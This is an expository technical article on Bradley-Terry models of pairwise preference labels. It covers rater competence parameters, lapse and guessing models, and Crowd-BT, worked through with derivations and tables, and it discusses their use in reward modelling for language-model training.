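# Bradley-Terry preference models with a rater competence parameter, and the limit of an expert rater

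## How the Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a number, its strength, and uses the strengths of two items to calculate the probability that the first wins a comparison with the second. Statisticians use it to rate chess players, wines and scientific journals. AI developers use it to turn judgments about text into scores for training language models, and to rank finished models on public leaderboards. The basic model treats all judges alike. An extended form adds a parameter for the judge's competence, and in the limit of a perfectly competent judge, the stronger item always wins.

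The Bradley-Terry model takes labelled pairs as input. A language model writes two outputs for the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The rater may be a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge. The label records which output the rater preferred but not how strongly. Some developers also ask for the strength of the preference, for instance on an eight-step scale that runs from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they still reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train on it.

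A rater could instead give each output a mark from one to five. Lambert describes both methods and calls training on comparisons the common practice. One possible reason is that comparisons are less affected by a rater's mood. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in a specimen of handwriting, and also in the specimen beside it. The mood changes the marks the person gives, but cancels out when the person compares the two specimens. Similarly, a harsh rater and a lenient one can give quite different marks and still agree on which output is better. Thurstone also noted that comparison can distort judgment, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse than it would alone.

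### The formula and its history

Let p_i be the strength of output i, a positive number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers output i to output j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An output three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Work on language models mostly uses another form, with a reward r_i that may take any value, positive or negative. Put p_i = exp(r_i) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i):

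exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic link, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Both forms describe the same model, but the one with rewards shows that only the reward gap Δ = r_i − r_j matters. Solving for the gap gives Δ = log(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds, which turns the raters' choices into a difference in scores. The gap grows as raters choose the other output less often. It is about 1 if they prefer one output in 73 comparisons out of 100, and about 3 if they prefer it in 95 out of 100.

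Thurstone's paper already contained a model of this kind, though with a different curve. Ernst Zermelo found the Bradley-Terry formula soon afterwards, while working on how to rate chess players. His paper is usually dated 1929, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, found the formula independently in 1952.

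Other researchers then looked for principles that imply the formula. In 1955, Good required odds to multiply along a chain: the odds of i over k equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k. This condition implies the model. Pick any item as a reference and let r_i be the log-odds of item i against it. Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum, so the log-odds of i over j must be r_i − r_j. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce considered choices among any number of options and required that the relative chances of choosing two options not depend on which others are available. With two options, his axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why some authors call the model the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

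### Noise in the rater's perception

These principles don't explain why a rater's choices would be random. Thurstone reasoned that because observers judge the same pair differently on different occasions, the impression an item makes must fluctuate around a typical value. The observer picks whichever item seems better at that moment. In symbols, the perceived value of output i is b_i = r_i + e_i, where e_i is random noise, and the rater prefers i to j when b_i is greater than b_j.

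The distribution of the noise determines the shape of the curve. Suppose each e_i is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side, and for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The derivation then takes a few lines, and Hamilton and colleagues credit it to Thompson and Singh (1967).

1. The probability that the perceived value of output i lies below x is F_i(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − r_i))). With p_i = exp(r_i), this becomes exp(−p_i exp(−x)).
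2. Differentiating gives the density f_i(x) = p_i exp(−x) exp(−p_i exp(−x)).
3. Output i wins if its perceived value is x and that of output j is lower, for any x. The probability of this is the integral of f_i(x) F_j(x) over all x.
4. The product f_i(x) F_j(x) equals p_i exp(−x) exp(−(p_i + p_j) exp(−x)). Apart from the factor p_i/(p_i + p_j), this is the density of a Gumbel variable with strength p_i + p_j.
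5. A density integrates to 1, so the factor p_i/(p_i + p_j) is all that remains.

The noise here has a fixed spread. Halving that spread would have the same effect as doubling every reward gap. The most common way to represent a rater's competence is to multiply the reward gap by a factor, called β or deliberateness.

Thompson and Singh also proposed a reason why the noise might be Gumbel. They supposed that an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal curve. If the largest stimulus dominates, the limit for many common kinds of stimulus is the Gumbel distribution. The formula does not depend on this explanation. Hamilton and colleagues show that perceived values with an exponential distribution, whose means are the strengths p_i, give exactly the same formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from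 Preferences*, a 2026 paper on reward modelling, uses no separate noise terms in its proof and directly assumes that the difference between the two perceived values follows a logistic distribution. A good fit of the logistic curve is therefore weak evidence about how a rater forms impressions.

Thurstone assumed that the noise was normal. In the simplest of his five cases, every item has the same spread s and the two noise terms are independent, so the difference between them has spread √2·s. The probability that the rater prefers i is then Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With the units matched, the normal curve Φ(Δ/1.7) stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve σ(Δ) everywhere. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The relative difference between the curves is larger at large gaps. At a gap of 6, the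 worse output wins about one comparison in 400 under the logistic curve and about one in 4,800 under the matched normal curve. Telling the curves apart there would take a very large number of comparisons, because raters almost never disagree about such pairs.

### An example with three outputs

If three outputs A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3, their strengths are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.09. The probability that a rater prefers B to A is 2.72/3.72, or σ(1), and the same formula gives the probabilities for the other pairs.

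| Comparison | Reward gap | Odds | Bradley-Terry probability | Matched normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| C over B | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| C over A | 3 | 20.09 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.961 |

The odds multiply as Good required, since 2.72 times 7.39 is about 20.09. Under Luce's axiom, a rater who sees all three outputs at once has an 84.4% chance of choosing C, 11.4% of choosing B and 4.2% of choosing A, so the rater is still 7.39 times as likely to choose C as B.

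Adding 10 to every reward gives 10, 11 and 13. The gaps stay at 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities in the table do not change. The shift multiplies every strength p_i by exp(10), which cancels from the fraction. The labels therefore do not set a zero point, and a reward of 13 does not mean that an output is good. All three outputs could be wrong answers. Lambert notes that a model can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which every output is incorrect, but the learned score will not show this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* counts the missing zero point as a main weakness of the standard approach, because it leaves developers without a trustworthy threshold for accepting an output. Since raters compare outputs to the same prompt, the constant could also differ between prompts without affecting the labels.

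Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 0, 2 and 6 raises the probability that a rater prefers B to A from 0.731 to 0.881. The spread of the noise sets the unit in which the model measures reward.

### From labels to a reward model and a policy

In practice nobody knows the rewards beforehand, and the developer has to find them from the labels. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a single label that probability is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and for the whole dataset it is the product over all pairs. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each pair contributes the loss

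−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, falls to 0.05 when the chosen output is ahead by 3, and climbs to 3.05 when it is behind by 3. In the gradient, each label pushes the chosen output's reward up and the rejected output's reward down by 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Stanford's lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe this as surprise driving the learning, because an upset moves the rewards a lot and an expected result hardly moves them. Making one such update after every game, with a fixed step size, gives the Elo rating system used in chess. The slides list the language-model leaderboard Chatbot Arena among Elo's applications.

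For a fixed list of items, the pushes balance when each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues also show that, once the schedule of comparisons is known, the win totals contain all the information the data hold about the strengths, so it doesn't matter which opponents an item beat. The pushes balance at finite rewards only if the labels conflict enough, which they don't when the better output always wins.

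A fixed list of scores is little help with a language model, which will write outputs that no rater has compared. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. According to Lambert, the usual design is a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the network's final internal state into a score. The network scores both outputs of a pair, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss above. Most developers make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

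The reward model then takes the place of the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lambert's account, the developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects preference labels and fits a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the learned reward only approximates what people want, optimising it too hard leads to outputs that score well but are not good. The usual remedy is to maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger KL coefficient τ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect here either,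 because it raises the average equally for every policy. The sizes of the gaps between rewards do have an effect, because the policy trades reward against the penalty, so a gap of 3 justifies a larger move from the starting model than a gap of 1.

### Assumptions about the raters

The reward r_i is indexed by output and not by rater, so all raters share one reward. Thurstone recognized this restriction. He treated the normal curve as part of the definition of his scale when one observer judged the same pair many times, but as an assumption when each person in a group judged once. He thought the assumption was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". If raters choose B over A in 73% of labels, the formula gives a reward gap of about 1, whether every rater wavers between the two or 73% of raters would always choose B and the rest would always choose A.

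The model also assumes that the labels are independent given the rewards, so the likelihood is the product of the individual label probabilities. If a rater sees a pair twice and remembers the first answer, the second label adds a factor to the product but no new information. Biases that raters share do more harm, because a larger dataset does not average them out. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases in preference data, and if most raters have it, their errors will tend to favor longer answers.

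Finally, the model assumes that the noise has the same spread for every rater, which means that all raters are equally skilled. A hurried rater's label therefore counts as much in the win totals as a careful rater's. Suppose the true gap is 3, and half of the labels come from raters who choose the better output 95.3% of the time, as in the table, and half from people who click at random. The better output then wins 72.6% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 3 to just under 1.

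## Deliberateness: a factor on the reward gap

The basic Bradley-Terry model gives every rater the same amount of noise. To let raters differ, write the perceived value of output i as b_i = r_i + s·e_i, where e_i is the same Gumbel noise as before and s is a positive number that stretches or shrinks it. The rater prefers i to j when r_i + s·e_i is greater than r_j + s·e_j. Dividing both sides by s gives the original model with every reward divided by s, so the rater prefers i with probability σ(Δ/s). With β = 1/s, this becomes

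P(i over j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j)) = σ(βΔ).

The factor β is the rater's deliberateness. If a rater's impressions of an output hardly vary between readings, s is small and β is large. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses the same derivation, with a noise scale that can differ from prompt to prompt.

At β = 0, the product βΔ is zero for any reward gap Δ, so the rater picks either output with equal probability. At β = 1, the formula is the standard Bradley-Terry model. Larger values make the S-shaped curve steeper, and as β goes to infinity the curve becomes a step and the rater always picks the better output. The table shows how often a rater picks the better output when the reward gap is 1.

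| Deliberateness β | Noise scale 1/β | Probability of a correct label at Δ = 1 | Errors at Δ = 1 | Gap needed for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.500 | 1 in 2 | none is enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.622 | 1 in 2.6 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 in 3.7 | 2.94 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.917 | 1 in 12 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.29 |

### The smallest gap a rater can resolve

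The last column gives the smallest gap at which a rater is right at least 95% of the time. Solving σ(βΔ) = 0.95 gives Δ = log(19)/β, or about 2.94/β. β works like the resolution of a measuring instrument, in that doubling it halves the gap the rater can reliably detect. No finite β eliminates errors. A rater with β = 10 almost never errs at a gap of 1 but is right only 62% of the time at a gap of 0.05, the same accuracy as a rater with β = 0.5 at a gap of 1.

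Errors are therefore most common on close pairs. If the gaps in a dataset are spread evenly over a wide range, integrating the error probability σ(−βΔ) over them shows that half of all errors fall on pairs with a gap below 0.88/β, and about 93% on pairs below the 95% threshold. Because errors depend on the gaps, the same rater can make 5% errors on one dataset and 40% on another, so an error rate does not describe a rater unless one knows which pairs the rater saw.

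If a developer accepts the rater's choice on a pair with reward gap Δ, the expected loss of reward is Δ·σ(−βΔ), the gap times the chance of an error. This loss is small for narrow gaps, because an error loses little reward, and for wide gaps, because errors are rare. It peaks at about 0.28/β, when the gap is about 1.28/β.

### Names for the same factor

With more than two outputs to choose from, the rater picks output i with probability proportional to exp(βr_i). This is Luce's choice rule with every strength p_i raised to the power β, so odds of 3 to 1 at β = 1 become 9 to 1 at β = 2. Machine-learning researchers call the same expression a softmax with temperature 1/β. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy, and a hotter system is more random. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*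 (2024), a paper on human-robot interaction, calls β the inverse temperature.

Researchers who infer people's goals from their choices usually call this model Boltzmann rationality and β the rationality coefficient. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites Luce for the model. Some authors write α instead of β, and others use the inverse, 1/β, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses the word "temperature" for a parameter that is 0 for random labels and 1 for the standard model. Like β, this parameter increases as labels become less random, whereas temperature in physics increases with randomness. In educational testing, the factor that multiplies the difference between a student's ability and a question's difficulty is called discrimination.

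The Gumbel noise is one justification for the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another, which does not involve perception. Suppose we know only that a person's choices earn a certain average reward. Among all the ways of choosing that earn this average, the paper uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, because any other would assume something extra about the person. The result is the Boltzmann model, and β is smaller when the average is further below the best possible.

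For each labelled pair k, let P_k be the probability that the rater chooses the first output, and let Δ_k be the reward gap.

1. The entropy of the choice is −P_k log P_k − (1 − P_k) log(1 − P_k), and its derivative with respect to P_k is log((1 − P_k)/P_k).
2. The sum of P_kΔ_k over all pairs measures the reward that the rater's choices earn. Holding it fixed adds a term βΔ_k to the derivative, where β is a Lagrange multiplier, a single number shared by all pairs.
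3. At the maximum, log((1 − P_k)/P_k) + βΔ_k = 0, and therefore P_k = σ(βΔ_k).

The argument justifies an assumption that a modeller can use when only the rater's average performance is known. It is not evidence that people choose this way. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* describes the mismatch between the model and actual human behavior as a bottleneck for robots that work with people.

### What one rater's labels can determine

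Suppose one rater labels every pair in a dataset. The labels then determine the products βΔ but cannot separate β from the rewards. To see this, multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c. For any pair,

(β/c)(c·r_i − c·r_j) = β(r_i − r_j),

so the probability of every possible label stays the same, and so does the likelihood of the whole dataset. No number of extra labels helps, because each of them has the same probability under both sets of values. The product itself can be learned. Since σ is strictly increasing, two sets of values that give the same probability for a pair must agree on βΔ for that pair.

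The three outputs in the earlier example have rewards 0, 1 and 3. A rater with β = 2.4 labels them exactly as a standard rater would if the rewards were 0, 2.4 and 7.2. The ratio of the gaps is 1 to 2 in both cases, so we can still infer from the labels that C beats B by twice as much as B beats A.

Developers can therefore set β = 1 without fitting the labels any worse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) confirms that standard methods treat β as a fixed number. With β fixed at 1, reward is measured in units of the rater's noise, so the scale of the scores depends on the rater's skill. If one developer hires a rater with β = 0.5 and another hires one with β = 2.4, their reward models will rank A, B and C identically, but the second developer's scores will be 4.8 times as far apart. If both use the same KL coefficient τ, the second developer's policy will also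 move further from its starting point, as if τ had been divided by 4.8. Neither developer can tell from the scores alone whether a large gap means that the outputs differ a lot or that the rater was careful.

Separating the two requires outside information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning outputs whose rewards are already known. Having several raters label the same outputs also helps, because the rewards are then the same for every rater and the ratios of their β values can be estimated from the labels.

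Most papers on direct preference optimisation (DPO) use β for a different quantity, the KL coefficient τ. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It computes the reward of an output as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The developer chooses τ, and it carries no information about the rater.

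### Annotator ability and the spread of rewards

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) use β for an annotator's ability and calculate the expected fraction of labels the annotator gets right. They assume that a language model writes two outputs for a prompt and that the rewards of its outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation w. The gap Δ between the two rewards is then normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √2·w. The expected accuracy is the average of σ(β|Δ|) over this distribution, and it depends only on the product βw.

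When β times the standard deviation of the gap is 1, the annotator labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. Accuracy rises to 77.8% when this product is 2 and to 84.3% at about 3.2. (The paper lists these accuracies against values of β²w², but they fit β² times the variance of the gap, which is twice β²w².) Accuracy rises slowly because a normal distribution puts many gaps near zero, where even an able annotator is close to guessing. Sun and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve the labels by finding better annotators or by collecting outputs that differ more in quality.

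Sun and colleagues propose widening the reward gaps by comparing outputs to different prompts. If some prompts tend to get better answers than others, that difference adds to the variation in the gap. If the variance of the average reward between prompts equals the variance of rewards within a prompt, the variance of the gap doubles, and with β = 1 and w = 1 the expected accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.8%. They prove that expected accuracy never falls if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak and the annotator's accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate. The curve σ(βΔ) meets the second condition for positive gaps.

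When one output is much better, however, almost every label goes the same way, so the labels hardly show how much better it is. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the error in a learned gap. Its denominator contains the product of the two choice probabilities, which is close to zero for lopsided pairs. They conclude that annotators should compare outputs fairly close in reward, even though labels are more accurate when the gap is wide.

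Sun and colleagues used simulated annotators in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), because human annotators would have been expensive and their β unknown. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and the simulated annotator chose the better output with probability σ(βΔ). As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5%. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels at each setting. The outputs came from six language models (three open models and a fine-tuned version of each), and the prompts came from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. To test a trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 outputs for each new prompt and looked up the true reward of its pick.

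The experiment compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains a classifier to predict whether an output won its comparison. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers lost less performance than Bradley-Terry and overtook it.

Labels that compared outputs to different prompts gave better reward models than ordinary labels at β = 1. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten outputs per prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked outputs or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, ordinary labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. They helped less with the best and worst outputs. Two outputs picked at random had reward gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets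 probably have the same weakness.

The simulated annotators were built to follow σ(βΔ), so these results show what happens if the formula is right but don't test whether it is. The comparisons across prompts were also easier than they would be for people, because the simulation used one reward scale for all prompts and kept β the same. A person may well be less consistent when comparing a good recipe with a mediocre proof than when comparing two recipes.

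### Do human raters repeat their own answers?

If a rater labels the same pair twice, with fresh noise each time, the formula predicts that the two labels will agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², where P = σ(βΔ). Agreement should be 50% for equally good outputs, 61% at βΔ = 1 and 90.5% at the 95% threshold. A rater who never wavers would always agree with their earlier label. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators like this, who have fixed biases and always make the same choice. The randomness in their derivation comes from which annotator gets the pair. Repeated labels from one person can distinguish fixed biases from wavering.

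Such data are scarce, because in most preference datasets no rater judges the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants submitted questions they had asked ChatGPT and compared two answers to each, one of which drew on stored information about them. They could call one answer much or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of cases. If all pairs were equally hard, P would be 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so the figure might be higher if participants had to pick a winner.

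Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs on which the participant had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) for pairs with a slight preference. The formula predicts a difference in this direction if a strong preference indicates a wide gap. But with so few pairs, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, also provides evidence from a larger dataset. It compares 2,990 human choices with an automated judge's scores, not with the same people's earlier answers. The judge gave the higher score to the person's choice in 72.4% of cases, and more often when its two scores were further apart. The difference in scores is a proxy for the unknown true gap. A disagreement can also reflect a difference in taste or an error by the judge, so the 72.4% does not give a value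 of β for any one person.

Both results are consistent with labels becoming more reliable as the gap grows. Many curves besides the logistic have this property, and neither study tests whether the logistic curve has the right shape.

How consistently people judge also depends on what they are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two outputs were on a five-point scale. When they re-rated some pairs after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But similarity is a more descriptive question than preference, and a one-point shift may be enough to reverse a preference between two closely matched outputs.

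*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much less stable answers to questions about values. In one dataset, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and an annotator's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. In a second dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers chose this case because it was inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistency is. Ratings are also probably less stable than comparisons, because they depend more on the rater's mood.

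Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object that similar numbers can also arise when an annotator has no preference, or responds to the wording of the question or the order of the answers. They argue that adding parameters for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model would not solve this, because each cause calls for a different remedy: discarding the labels in one case and rewriting the question in another. In σ(βΔ), βΔ is near zero both for a rater who has no opinion about two greetings and for a rater who is too hurried to read them.

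## Random answers, flipped labels and skill that depends on the question

A rater with a low β makes most errors on close pairs and hardly any on obvious ones. But people also click the wrong button, mix up the left and right outputs, or stop reading after an hour of labelling, and these mistakes can happen however wide the gap is. No positive β can represent a rater who gets one pair in twenty wrong at every large gap, because σ(βΔ) approaches 1 as Δ grows.

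The flip model adds a second step to the choice. The rater prefers output i with probability σ(βΔ), as before, but then records the opposite label with probability ε, the lapse rate. The label favors i if the rater prefers i and records it correctly, or prefers j and records the opposite. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(i over j) = (1 − ε)σ(βΔ) + ε(1 − σ(βΔ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔ).

Other researchers assume that raters sometimes guess. In this mixture model, rater k makes an informed judgment with probability q_k and otherwise tosses a coin:

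P(i over j) = q_kσ(βΔ) + (1 − q_k)/2.

Setting ε = (1 − q_k)/2 in the flip model makes 1 − 2ε equal to q_k, so the two formulas are the same. A rater who guesses on 40% of pairs therefore has a lapse rate of 20%, since half of the guesses agree with the judgment the rater would have made. We cannot tell from the labels whether a rater guesses on 40% of pairs or reverses the label on 20% of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes the mixture as an annotator with two modes, one fully committed and one random, and treats both the mixture and the model with β as cases of a more general annotator model.

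Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the mixture in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human comparisons. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds on average. To fit the reward, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered uniformly at random, so q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of error that does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. Assuming the same 10% for every contractor corrected for lapses but did not distinguish careful contractors from careless ones.

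### A ceiling on accuracy

The probability of choosing the first output is an S-shaped function of the reward gap. Lowering β stretches the curve horizontally, so a larger gap is needed to bring the probability close to 0 or 1. Raising ε compresses it vertically, so the probability stays between ε and 1 − ε however large the gap is.

The table compares two raters who are equally accurate at a gap of 1. The first has β = 1 and never guesses. The second is more perceptive, with β = 2.04, but guesses on 40% of pairs.

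| Reward gap Δ | Accuracy with β = 1, ε = 0 | Accuracy with β = 2.04, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.800 |

At a gap of 5, the first rater errs about once in 150 labels and the second about once in five. The expected loss of reward is 0.03 with the first rater and 1.0 with the second. With lapses, the loss keeps growing as the gap widens, roughly as εΔ.

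Close pairs do little to distinguish the two kinds of error, because near a gap of zero the flip model has almost the same curve as a Bradley-Terry model with deliberateness (1 − 2ε)β, which is 1.22 for the second rater. Wider gaps distinguish them better. A developer who ignores lapses and fits β to this rater's labels will get 1 from pairs with a gap of 1, but only 0.28 from pairs with a gap of 5. A fitted β that falls as the gaps widen is therefore a sign of lapses, provided the developer has an independent measure of the gaps.

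Lapses could also explain why raters contradict themselves. Even if every pair were obvious, raters with a 20% lapse rate would agree with their earlier choices 68% of the time, the same rate as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### How much a surprising label counts

The choice of error model affects what a reward model learns from a label that contradicts its current scores. With β = 1, let Δ be the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score. Under Bradley-Terry, the gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ), which is 1/2 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the chosen output scores far lower. An accidental click on the worse output of an obvious pair therefore moves the scores about twice as much as a careful judgment between two outputs with equal scores.

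For the mixture, the loss is −log(qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2). The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so differentiating the loss gives a push of strength

(1 − σ(Δ)) × qσ(Δ) / (qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2).

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry push. The fraction after it is, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the rater made an informed judgment, given the label and current scores. The table uses the 10% guessing rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

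| Chosen score minus rejected score | Bradley-Terry push | Probability that the label was informed | Push under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.945 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.829 | 0.606 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.461 | 0.439 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A mildly surprising label still has a large effect on the reward model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is largest, at about 0.63, when the chosen output scores 1.5 below the rejected one. As the gap widens beyond that, a lapse becomes an increasingly likely explanation for the label, and the gradient shrinks toward zero. The loss from a single label never exceeds about 3.0 under the mixture, whereas under Bradley-Terry it is about 10 when the chosen output scores 10 below the rejected one, and it keeps rising as the gap grows.

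The discount depends on the current scores being roughly right. If an early batch of bad labels has put a poor output far above better ones, correct labels will look like lapses and do little to lower its score. A standard Bradley-Terry model would recover faster because it doesn't discount upsets.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses this weight to rank image-compression systems and language models. Each rater has their own q_k. The algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation, alternates between weighting the labels and updating the scores and the q_k. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar idea to train language models. It infers how likely each label is to be correct and gives suspicious pairs less weight.

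### Crowd-BT, spammers and adversaries

A rater may also be worse than random. Someone who misreads the instructions and marks the worse output each time, or who wants to sabotage the ranking, will produce mostly wrong labels. The mixture cannot represent either person, since a rater with q_k = 0 still chooses the better output half the time.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model that can. They wanted to rank documents or images from comparisons by workers hired online, and to learn the quality of each worker along with the ranking. Their model, known as Crowd-BT, gives each rater a number η_k between 0 and 1:

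P_k(i over j) = η_kσ(Δ) + (1 − η_k)σ(−Δ).

Since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), this is the flip model with β = 1 and a personal lapse rate ε_k = 1 − η_k. A rater with η_k = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. At η_k = 0.5, the two terms sum to one half for every pair, which describes a spammer who clicks at random. Below 0.5, the rater chooses the worse output more often than not, and at η_k = 0, every label is the reverse of a Bradley-Terry rater's.

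Under Crowd-BT, an adversary can be as informative as an honest rater. Suppose that output C's score is 3 higher than output A's. A rater with η_k = 0.9 chooses C 86% of the time, and one with η_k = 0.1 chooses it 14% of the time. If the learner knows the second rater's η_k, it can treat that rater's votes for A as evidence for C and learn as much as it does from the first. Only the spammer's labels carry no information. But the learner cannot tell adversaries from honest raters by the labels alone, because replacing every η_k by 1 − η_k and reversing the sign of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Someone has to assume that most raters are honest, or check some of the answers.

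A negative β can also represent reversed labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with a model that multiplies the reward gap by a factor β for each rater, which can be positive or negative. With β = −1, this model gives the same probabilities as Crowd-BT with η_k = 0. In other cases, the two models differ when the gap is wide. A rater with a negative β almost always picks the worse output when the difference is obvious, whereas a Crowd-BT rater with η_k = 0.1 still picks the better one about 10% of the time.

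Aczel and colleagues compared their mixture with Crowd-BT and with a Bradley-Terry model that treats all raters alike. In one test, raters compared images from 28 compression models. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top-ranked model matched the winner on the official leaderboard of a 2024 competition. When they used only raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and screen, all three methods matched the winner at least 97% of the time. With unscreened raters, the mixture did so in 61.4% of samples, Crowd-BT in 32.4% and the model that treats raters alike in 23.6%. The mixture improved the overall ranking only slightly. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.843 for the mixture and about 0.837 for the other two methods.

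These figures do not cleanly compare guessing with flipping. The test used a Crowd-BT program from Google Research, which Aczel and colleagues describe as a simplified version of the model by Chen and colleagues. The program also used a different fitting method, which may explain part of the gap. Aczel and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells evaluations of rater quality and paid for the dataset.

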